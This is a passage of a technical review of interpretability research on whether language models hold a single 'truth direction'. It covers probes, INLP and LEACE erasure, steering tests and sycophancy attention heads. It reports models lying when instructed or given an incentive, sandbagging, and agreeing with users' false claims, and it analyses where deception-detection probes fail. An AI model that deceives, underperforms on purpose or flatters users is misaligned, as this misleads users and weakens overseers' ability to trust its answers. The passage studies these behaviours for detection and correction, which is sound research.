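The relationship also holds for probes unrelated to truth. In the later paper, Ying and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 for probes that classify gender and 0.94 for probes on general language tasks such as sorting news by topic. The relationship isn't completely automatic, because they calculated the cosine on one half of each dataset and the AUROC on the other. The result therefore shows that the probes' scores behave consistently across the two halves. The R² fell to 0.79 when they used the simpler difference between averages as the reference direction.

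The Mahalanobis cosine therefore describes transfer well but does little to explain it. Calculating it requires labelled examples from the new domain, and researchers who have those can measure the AUROC directly. Low ordinary cosines are weak evidence that tasks have separate truth features, and replacing them with Mahalanobis cosines would mostly repeat the results in the transfer table.

The ordinary cosine can also make directions look too similar. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gave models a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. It trained one probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, and another on conversations with both allies and rivals. In a Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, the ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while the other probe had 1.000. Yet in four models trained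 with rewards to play this game, the two probes' directions had an ordinary cosine of 0.53 to 0.59.

With allies, the true bit is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe for truth and a probe for the expected answer fit the training labels equally well. Any count of "truth directions" depends on this kind of detail in the training data.

Some of the differences between directions seem systematic. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares the truth directions for different categories of statement in 14 small models. The arrangement of these directions was similar in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. Random noise in each model's probes would not produce such agreement, but quirks in a shared set of statements might.

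### Iterative nullspace projection

Instead of comparing directions, researchers can remove one and see what is left. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which for a true-or-false label works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Remove each text's position along that direction, replacing h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.
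4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

Each round of INLP produces a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, but the number of rounds is not a count of truth features. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then applied INLP to the activations. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. All the data involved one kind of deception, so the directions can't each represent a different kind of lie.

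A single signal can produce several directions if the model stores it in more than one place. Suppose two activations both average 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The best probe weights them in the ratio 25 to 4 and has an AUROC of almost exactly 1. After INLP removes that direction, the noisier copy of the signal is still largely intact, and a second probe has an AUROC of 0.99. The two probes' directions are orthogonal even though both detect the same signal.

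If a probe's direction has a cosine of c with the line joining the average activations for true and false statements, removing that direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the distance between the averages, or 95 per cent when c is 0.3. Probes often point well away from this line because training also favours directions with less noise, so INLP can take many rounds to remove a signal that a different method removes in one.

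### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) describes such a method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, if and only if every class has the same average activations. To erase the distinction between true and false, researchers therefore only need to make the two averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

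1. Subtract the overall average, then rescale and rotate the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated (whitening).
2. Find the direction that joins the true and false averages in the whitened space, and remove each text's position along it.
3. Reverse the whitening and add the overall average back.

For a true-or-false label, this removes only one direction. In the example with two copies of a signal, it would equalise the averages for true and false statements in both activations at once, and a second linear probe would find nothing.

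Other experiments confirm that the number of dimensions depends on the method. *LEACE* erased information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Erasing this information affected BERT's predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE, but at layer 6 with INLP. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single step that removed the difference between the groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

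LEACE removes one direction by design, so it can't show that truth has only one dimension. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe must score 0.5 on the data used for the erasure, so that score isn't evidence that the erasure works on new data. Information can also survive inside subgroups. In their study of chest X-rays, they used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

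The same thing could happen with negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* proposes two truth directions, one of which reverses under negation. That direction cancels out of the averages when half the sentences are negated, so LEACE would leave it untouched, and a probe trained only on affirmative sentences would still work.

### General, partly shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues adapted INLP to look for directions with different degrees of generality. In the first stage of their method, Stratified INLP, they trained a probe on all the domains together and removed its direction, and they did this five times. All five directions worked well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

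They then removed directions common to smaller groups of domains. Three were common to definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and six more were common to definitions, empirical facts and fiction. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time and extracted four directions for each. Most of these directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

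This is good evidence that some information about truth is specific to a domain, but it doesn't show how much. The researchers removed shared information until little was left, so the remaining directions were bound to transfer poorly. They also chose how many directions to remove at each step. The main text lists 14 shared directions, while the appendix describes removing about 21.

To look for directions shared by only some domains, they used LEACE to erase one of the five truth types, then trained new probes on each domain. Probes for the other truth types still worked perfectly in their own domains. If one direction carried all the information about truth, these probes would have failed. But a small domain-specific signal is enough to produce this result. Suppose a shared signal separates true from false by 2 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a domain's own signal separates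 them by only 0.2 units, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either signal alone gives an AUROC of 0.998, so erasing the larger, shared one barely affects a retrained probe.

The new probes transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others, depending on which truth type the researchers had erased. They conclude that different domains share different, partly overlapping sets of directions.

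One signal stored in two places could produce a similar pattern if its strength in each place varied by domain. The table shows invented distances between the averages for true and false statements in two activations. The last column gives the first distance minus the second. If both activations are equally noisy, this difference is what remains after erasing the direction for definitions.

| Domain | First activation | Second activation | Remaining difference |
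|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empirical facts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fiction | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logic | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A probe trained on any one domain works on all the others before the erasure. Afterwards, a new probe trained on empirical facts still works on fiction but ranks false logical statements above true ones. Two dimensions of the activations carry information about truth, but they carry the same information.

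Ying and colleagues also estimated how much of the activation space each group of domains shares. They divided the space into subspaces, one for every possible group of domains. They assumed that a probe transfers from one domain to another through the subspaces both domains share, and that erasing a domain destroys every subspace that domain uses. In the best fit, with a penalty that favoured using few subspaces, the subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity.

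The assumption about erasure is doubtful, because LEACE removes only one direction and a subspace can contain several. In the invented example, definitions use both activations, but erasing definitions leaves plenty of information about the other domains in those activations. The model would treat that information as not shared with definitions, and so underestimate its generality.

### Comparison with a bifactor model

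These results resemble a bifactor model. The directions that work in every domain correspond to the general factor, and those that work in only one correspond to group factors. On this view, researchers who find a general truth direction and those who find separate ones could both be right.

The comparison with a bifactor model is imperfect. A bifactor model has one general factor, while Ying and colleagues extracted five general directions and could have extracted more. Its group factors usually belong to separate clusters of tests, but the partly shared directions that Ying and colleagues found overlap. More importantly, the factors in a bifactor model are uncorrelated, whereas INLP only guarantees that the directions are at right angles, and the scores of probes at right angles can still correlate at 0.98. The five general directions could therefore all measure one general factor.

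A bifactor model also estimates how much of the variance each factor explains, and researchers can reject it if it fits badly. INLP measures how accurate each direction is, but a tiny signal with little noise can be as accurate as a large one, so accuracy doesn't show which directions account for most of the difference between true and false statements.

A better test of whether two directions represent different concepts is to find texts on which the concepts differ. A direction for factual truth and a direction for the expected answer should give different results when a model has to deceive a rival. If two directions rank the texts the same way in every such test, there is little reason to count them separately. Researchers could also run INLP on something that is clearly a single fact, such as Jayabahu's secret bit. If that also yielded dozens of directions, finding dozens for truth would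 be unremarkable.

### Choosing a subspace for a probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ask which part of the activation space a probe should learn from, rather than counting directions. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios involving deception and tested them on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

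They first found the 100 principal components that captured the most variance in the role-play activations. To find the ones that transferred best, they started with none and repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the test dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, but the search used labels from the test dataset to choose the components. The search needed only 8 to 15 components.

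The table shows AUROCs for the two datasets on which ordinary transfer was worst. The last column is for a probe trained directly on the test dataset, using all 100 components.

| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen by the search | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

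The search nearly matched direct training, so the role-play data contained enough information to learn a useful probe for each dataset. But this is weaker evidence for a common deception feature than it appears, because unrelated deception signals in two datasets would still point the same way on about half the components by chance. A search that can see the test labels would keep those components and drop the rest. Yoo and Skapars tested the chosen components on examples left out of the search, but a chance match between two datasets would hold for those examples too.

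If there were one common feature, the search should keep choosing the same components across datasets. It chose five components for more than one dataset, but with selections of this size, we would expect three or four by chance.

The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars instead chose the components most useful for detecting sandbagging and trained a probe on them using the role-play data. That probe did worse than chance on sandbagging, so the two datasets seem to require partly opposite weights on those components.

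The strongest evidence for a transferable feature comes from selecting components without using the test datasets. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice. On the insider trading reports, this closed 78 per cent of the gap between ordinary transfer and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25 per cent.

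The selected components tended to reflect more abstract contrasts, while the role-play probe relied more on surface features of its training data. This suggests that some of the poor transfer in earlier studies came from probes learning the wrong part of the space. But the experiment used only one model and one source of training data, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing the selected components while the model was running changed its answers.

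## Testing a truth direction by steering

Probes and erasure show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Testing claim (d) requires steering, because the claim is that moving the activations along one direction changes all the honesty behaviours together.

### Why a readable direction may not affect behaviour

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In the secret-bit game, for example, the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu points out that a probe with perfect accuracy may therefore be detecting a retained copy of the prompt, which later layers could leave unused.

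Even if the model uses the information, the direction that best detects it may steer poorly. Suppose one activation averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but also varies with how formal the text is, with a standard deviation of 1. A second activation varies only with formality, and a third as strongly. The first activation alone has an AUROC of 0.92. A probe that subtracts three times the second activation from the first cancels out formality and separates true from false perfectly. But a push along the probe's direction mostly changes the second activation, and moves the first by only 32 per cent of the push's length. If later layers compute the answer from the first activation alone, the push will have only a weak effect on the answer.

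Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models using the directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, Σ is the covariance within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for unrelated variation, as the perfect probe does in the example, while a very large λ gives Δμ. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked better along directions closer to Δμ. When both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did. If steering along a probe's direction fails, researchers should therefore try Δμ before concluding that the model doesn't use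 the information.

A direction that separates examples well may still steer poorly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe at layer 5 or later perfectly separated real names from invented ones, but steering along its direction barely changed the model's behaviour. A refusal direction steered much better, although it was a weak detector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered.

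### The rank-one prediction

To test claim (d), researchers need a table with steering directions as rows and honesty behaviours as columns. Each cell gives the change in one behaviour after a push along one direction. For a small push of strength α along direction dᵢ, the change in behaviour j is approximately

Tᵢⱼ = α(gⱼ · dᵢ)

where gⱼ lists how strongly the behaviour responds to each activation. If a single internal quantity controls all the behaviours, these lists are multiples of one another, so gⱼ = bⱼg and

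Tᵢⱼ = α(g · dᵢ)bⱼ

Every direction then shifts the behaviours in the same proportions, so the rows of the table are multiples of one another and the table has rank one. For any two directions and any two behaviours, T₁₁T₂₂ = T₁₂T₂₁, similar to the rule for correlations in the one-factor model.

The table below uses invented data to show changes in the log-odds of an honest or correct answer for two models. Model A passes the test and model B fails it.

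| Source of direction | A: facts | A: flattery | A: pressure | B: facts | B: flattery | B: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In model A, every direction changes flattery twice as much as factual answers. The flattery direction has the weakest effect on flattery, but the test concerns only the proportions. In model B, the proportions depend on the direction, although the effects could look like a single dimension because every direction improves every behaviour. The factual direction changes factual answers twice as much as flattery, while the flattery direction changes flattery 4.5 times as much as factual answers. The closest rank-one table still accounts for 81 per cent of the sum of squared effects in model B, so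 a high percentage doesn't establish one dimension.

The test needs at least two behaviours and at least two clearly different directions, since near-copies of one direction will produce proportional rows in any model. It also needs precise measurements. With 500 questions and about half the answers honest, the change in log-odds between two independent runs has a standard error of about 0.13, which is large compared with many of the effects in the table. Using the same questions before and after steering usually reduces the error.

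Log-odds reduce the ceiling effects that distort percentages, but they are hard to estimate near 0 or 100 per cent. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), for example, steering a model towards antisocial traits raised its score for retaliating against a public insult from 2.0 to 3.4, but left its scores on two deception items unchanged at 1.0. Deception may be separate from aggression, or the model may have started so far from endorsing deception that a real shift didn't show.

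### Controls

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers, so researchers should repeat the experiment with random directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction for correctness had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, measured between the strongest negative and strongest positive pushes. The effect was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for an orthogonal one.

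Random directions should be the same size as the real one, but equal size doesn't guarantee equal disruption. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at the same side effect,

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over unrelated sentences

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-word probabilities before and after steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. Several strengths are also necessary, including negative ones. If a direction controls honesty, a small push should have a small effect and a push the other way should reverse it.

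Researchers should also add columns for behaviours that honesty shouldn't affect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) has the steered model choose between arbitrary options, such as red and blue, and counts any change as an error. A harder check uses two competing targets. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes vectors for rival ethical frameworks that move both frameworks' scores in the same direction. If an "honesty" vector and a "kindness" vector had the same effects on every behaviour, a rank-one table of honesty behaviours would be poor evidence of a dimension specific to honesty.

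Output quality matters because a model that produces nonsense or declines every question also tells fewer lies. But well-formed answers can still change for the wrong reason. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of features and removed small groups. Removing features that a truth probe weighted heavily and that also strongly affected the answer changed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that the probe weighted heavily but that did not strongly affect the answer changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

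Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False". In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. Steering made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest. A fair test should therefore include equal numbers of questions whose honest answers are "True" and "False".

### The first steering results

Two studies from 2023 made steering for truthfulness well known. In one of them, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each of a model's attention heads (components that move information between words). They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for every word the model generated, shifted each head's output towards its average for true answers.

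On TruthfulQA, steering raised Alpaca's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. When the model had to choose among given answers, its accuracy rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent. Steering could also make answers less informative, and an uninformative answer such as "I have no comment" still counts as truthful. In another model, Vicuna, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but the combined score rose only to 74.0 per cent, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent.

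Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA 7B, choosing the best steering strength for each. The last column shows the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering.

| Direction | Truthful and informative (%) | Side effect (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Probe | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference between averages | 42.3 | 0.27 |

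The difference between averages worked best, but it disturbed the model more than four times as much as the probe direction. The random direction disturbed the model so little that it was a weak control. Sadeghi and Becker's later comparison at equal side effects makes it more likely that the advantage over probes is real.

The same shifts, learned from TruthfulQA, raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This suggests that the directions affect more than answers about popular misconceptions. All four benchmarks measure accuracy, though, so the study doesn't show whether the directions affect lying.

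In *Representation Engineering* (2023), researchers gave LLaMA-2 chat models ordinary tasks with a request for either a truthful or an untruthful answer. They used the main difference in activations between the two as a truth direction, which they called a "reading vector". Adding this fixed vector raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter one.

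Another method in the same study raised accuracy much further, to 47.9 and 54.0 per cent. It ran each question with both requests and added the difference in activations, so the vector changed with each question. The largest gains are therefore weak evidence for a single direction that works for every question.

The study also proposed four tests of a direction: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it impairs performance, and whether putting it back restores performance. The researchers tried the first three on directions for how pleasant a situation is. The direction from logistic regression detected pleasantness most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour. A direction from contrasting prompts worked well for both detection and steering, yet removing it caused no noticeable drop in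 accuracy, perhaps because the model stores the same information elsewhere.

### Later tests of honesty and admitting ignorance

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested honesty vectors on MASK. Three steering methods raised the share of honest answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. The gains were largest when the model lied about well-known facts or facts supplied in the prompt, and more modest when it lied about statistics. These results are better evidence that different lies share a cause than gains on TruthfulQA are. But steering with one honesty vector can't show whether truthfulness is a single dimension, even if it improves every scenario or improves some more than others. Only steering with a second, different direction would show whether the relative sizes of the gains across scenarios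 stay the same.

Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. Among wrong answers that a model repeated in at most two of five attempts when asked again, steering increased the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Among those it repeated at least four times, the increase was 2 to 5 points. Random directions with the same side effect increased the share by 1 to 9 points among the wrong answers repeated at most twice.

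Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one, even when the model had given the correct answer in another attempt. The model can therefore admit ignorance more often with little change in accuracy. The direction may be narrower than its name suggests, because most of the "unknown" examples were questions that the model already declined to answer.

### General and domain-specific directions

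Ying and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of general and specific truth directions. They took both kinds from their repeated-removal procedure, Stratified INLP, and added them to the activations at layer 15 of Llama 8B. The test was 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

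The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer starts with 60 per cent of the probability shared by the two answers, a change of 0.05 raises its share to 61.2 per cent, and one of −0.07 lowers it to 58.3 per cent.

The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, averaging about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. They were very small when it favoured the wrong answer. Steering mostly adjusted the model's confidence and did not reliably correct its mistakes. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

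Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring without playing a causal role in truthful answers. However, a direction with no causal role should have an effect near zero, and the general direction's average effect was larger in size than the specific directions' effect. Ying and colleagues steered at a single strength, so we don't know whether steering the opposite way would have improved the answers, as it should if the direction controls accuracy but has the opposite sign. If steering either way made the answers worse, general disruption would be a better explanation. Comparing these small effects with those of random directions would also help to interpret them.

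The test also favoured the specific directions, because it measured factual recall and many of them came from datasets of factual statements. The researchers fitted the general direction partly to sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did. A direction that makes factual recall slightly worse might still reduce flattery or lying under pressure. The result is some evidence against using the general direction to improve factual answers. It doesn't test claim (d), because the experiment measured only one outcome, and a table with a single column has rank one unless it is all zeros.

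### Truth cones

Several directions can change the same behaviour. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of such directions in five Qwen and Gemma models. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which the directions v are at right angles to one another and none of the weights λ is negative. They trained the directions so that adding one made the model answer "Yes" to false statements, removing one made it answer "No" to true statements, and neither change had much effect on ordinary requests.

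They then sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured how often removing one turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 100 per cent for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B, it was at least 97 per cent. The rate was lower in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B it fell from 100 per cent with two dimensions to 27 per cent with five. Side effects on ordinary requests were small, with an average KL divergence below 0.05.

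A single truth direction can produce a five-dimensional cone of directions that steer the answer. If one direction g controls the answer, pushing the activations along any direction that isn't perpendicular to g will have some effect. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each make an angle of 63 degrees with g, and a push along any of them moves the activations along g by 45 per cent of the push's length.

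The removal results are harder to explain this way, because removing one of those five directions would take away only a fifth of the signal along g. But removal also deletes anything that true and false statements have in common along a direction, which could push every answer towards "No". Yu and colleagues trained the directions to produce "No" in response to true statements, so some of them may represent agreement rather than truth. Asking the model "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish the two, because the correct answers would be reversed.

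The study is good evidence that a single steering vector isn't the only way to change a truth judgement. It provides little evidence about whether different honesty behaviours have a common cause, since all the tests used simple factual statements.

### Spontaneous and instructed deception

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports separate steering directions for white lies, malicious lies, lies of omission and lies of commission. These would be evidence against a single dimension only if their relative effects on the types of lie differed from one direction to another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closer to testing this by steering each of two kinds of deception with directions taken from both kinds.

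Luikham told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive in the instructed setting, but gave it only an incentive in the spontaneous setting. Another language model rated the answers for deception from 0 to 100. The table shows average ratings for omission, with and without steering towards honesty.

| Prompt | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
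| Instruction to deceive | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Both directions reduced both kinds of deception, so they affect something the two settings share. But the instructed direction lowered the rating about twice as much for instructed omission as for spontaneous omission (65.9 and 32.3 points), while the spontaneous direction lowered the two by similar amounts (40.0 and 35.7). If the table had rank one, we would expect the spontaneous direction to reduce the instructed rating to about 7, but it fell only to 40. Converting the ratings to log-odds gives the same pattern.

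The spontaneous direction came from noisier labels, but noise alone can't explain the difference. If one quantity controlled both behaviours, a badly estimated direction would weaken the effects on both by the same proportion. The result therefore suggests a common cause as well as causes specific to each setting. This is only one comparison in one model, though, and the rating model agreed with a human only 82 per cent of the time about whether an answer was deceptive by omission.

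Luikham also tested random directions on the few spontaneous fabrications the model produced. Steering along the instructed direction turned 97 per cent of them into honest answers and the spontaneous direction 86 per cent, compared with an average of 35 per cent for six random directions. Without that control, a third of the cases could have looked like evidence of an honesty mechanism, even though steering in almost any direction would have changed them.

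Detection and steering worked best with different directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), while probes trained on instructed deception were weaker at detecting spontaneous deception (0.918). For steering, the instructed directions were generally more effective. Probes usually worked best on the words of the answer, but steering worked best with directions from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604.

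## Sycophancy and lying as a test case, before and after post-training

Sycophancy is a hard case for the claim that truthfulness is one dimension. In chat models, probes trained on other falsehoods barely detect sycophantic lies, but the same parts of a model seem to respond to a user's mistake and to any other false statement. It is also unclear how much of the separation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant (a chat model).

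### Attention heads that respond to false claims

The main evidence for shared machinery comes from Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a study of twelve open models from five developers. In the sycophancy prompts, a user gives an answer to a quiz question and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Both kinds of prompt come in a right version and a wrong version. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output differed between the two versions at the end of the prompt:

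w = |W(v⁺ − v⁻)|

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the head's average internal values for the two versions, and W is the matrix that turns them into the vector the head adds to the model's activations.

Pandey then compared the highest-ranked heads on the two tasks, taking about √N of a model's N heads for each task. About one head would overlap by chance. The tasks shared between 40 and 87 per cent of their top heads, with a median of 67 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same. The two tasks used different quiz questions, so the overlap can't come from particular facts.

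In the factual task, which Pandey calls "lying", the model reads a false statement and judges it, much as it reads a user's false claim in the sycophancy task. The model doesn't lie in the factual task, and neither measurement depends on whether it then answers honestly. The overlap is good evidence that models detect false claims with the same heads in both settings, but weaker evidence that flattery and lying have the same cause. When Pandey compared sycophancy with instructions to lie in seven models, the overlap was lower (a median of 36 per cent) but still far above chance.

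The heads might also carry a signal to reject a claim rather than one that it is false, because the correct reply to a false claim is "No" or "False" in both tasks. In Gemma, one end of the shared direction made words such as "none" and "nothing" more likely, and the other end did the same for "yes" and "agreed". Reversing the question would help separate the two explanations, as it would for truth cones.

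Pandey also traced the connections between heads by replacing the signal along one connection with the signal from a matched prompt and measuring the change in the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual judgement. In Microsoft's Phi-4, the correlations among sycophancy, factual judgement and instructed lying were between 0.988 and 0.995.

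A correlation this high can arise just because some connections matter a great deal in both tasks and the rest hardly at all. Suppose half the connections have no effect in either task, and the other half have effects drawn independently for each task, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation would be 0.98, even though the rankings of the strong connections in the two tasks would be unrelated. The result therefore shows that the same connections matter in both tasks, but they may not matter in the same proportions.

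### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with wrong users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on the true-or-false task only went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. Silencing other heads with equally large output weights moved the answers only about a sixth as much, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the effect.

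The unchanged accuracy also limits the case for a single mechanism. If these heads were necessary for judging isolated statements, silencing them should have lowered accuracy. Other components must be able to supply the information needed for those judgments, at least when no user is involved.

The effect varies between models. Qwen3 8B agreed with wrong users every time, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on the factual task stayed at 50 per cent, roughly chance, so it could hardly have fallen. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, although removing the sycophancy direction from the activations increased agreement by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes this to larger models having several routes to the same answer.

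Removing the direction from Gemma 2 27B raised its rate of agreement with users who were wrong from 10.5 to 100 per cent, but a model that answered "yes" to every user would also score 100 per cent.

### Agreement, praise and truth

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* presents the main evidence for separation. In a typical prompt, the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5. Accepting this false claim is sycophantic agreement, accepting a correct claim is genuine agreement, and telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. They derived a direction for each behaviour from the difference in average activations, then steered the model along it.

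Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point. Steering towards praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. Praise was less isolated in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards it changed praise by 38.8 points and the others by up to 7.9.

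These results are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement and praise upwards from low rates, so each had room to rise with the other. The results are weaker evidence that sycophantic agreement is separate from genuine agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. If a single tendency to agree controlled both, increasing it would raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Reducing it would lower genuine agreement but barely change sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so a single tendency could have produced the same selective effects.

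A test on TruthfulQA questions avoids part of this problem, because the model accepted the user's misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time before steering. Steering along the sycophantic direction still changed sycophancy 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. For the genuine agreement direction, the ratio was 2.9.

The angles between the directions are also compatible with a single truth direction. Suppose the activations are roughly

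h = c + a·A + t·T

where c is constant, a is 1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and t is 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. A is then a direction for agreement and T a direction for truth. If the four combinations are equally common, the method gives A − T for sycophantic agreement and A + T for genuine agreement. When A and T are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is

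(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

In Qwen3 30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. We would expect this if the model first represented only agreement, then added a truth signal about 93 per cent as strong as the agreement signal. The two nearly perpendicular directions could therefore come from one truth direction and one agreement direction.

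### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement differently. In their factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the assistant either gives in or keeps its position. In their opinion conversations, the assistant starts out neutral and either endorses the user's opinion after the objection or stays neutral. They trained probes on each type, with these AUROCs:

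| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy were much more similar in Gemma, where their cosine was 0.84, than in Llama, where it was −0.11. In Gemma, each vector worked well on both types. In Llama, the factual vector could move factual sycophancy over a range of 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy over a range of 19. For the opinion vector, the ranges were 11 and 59. These effects fail the rank-one test, since 22 × 59 is 1,298 but 19 × 11 is 209.

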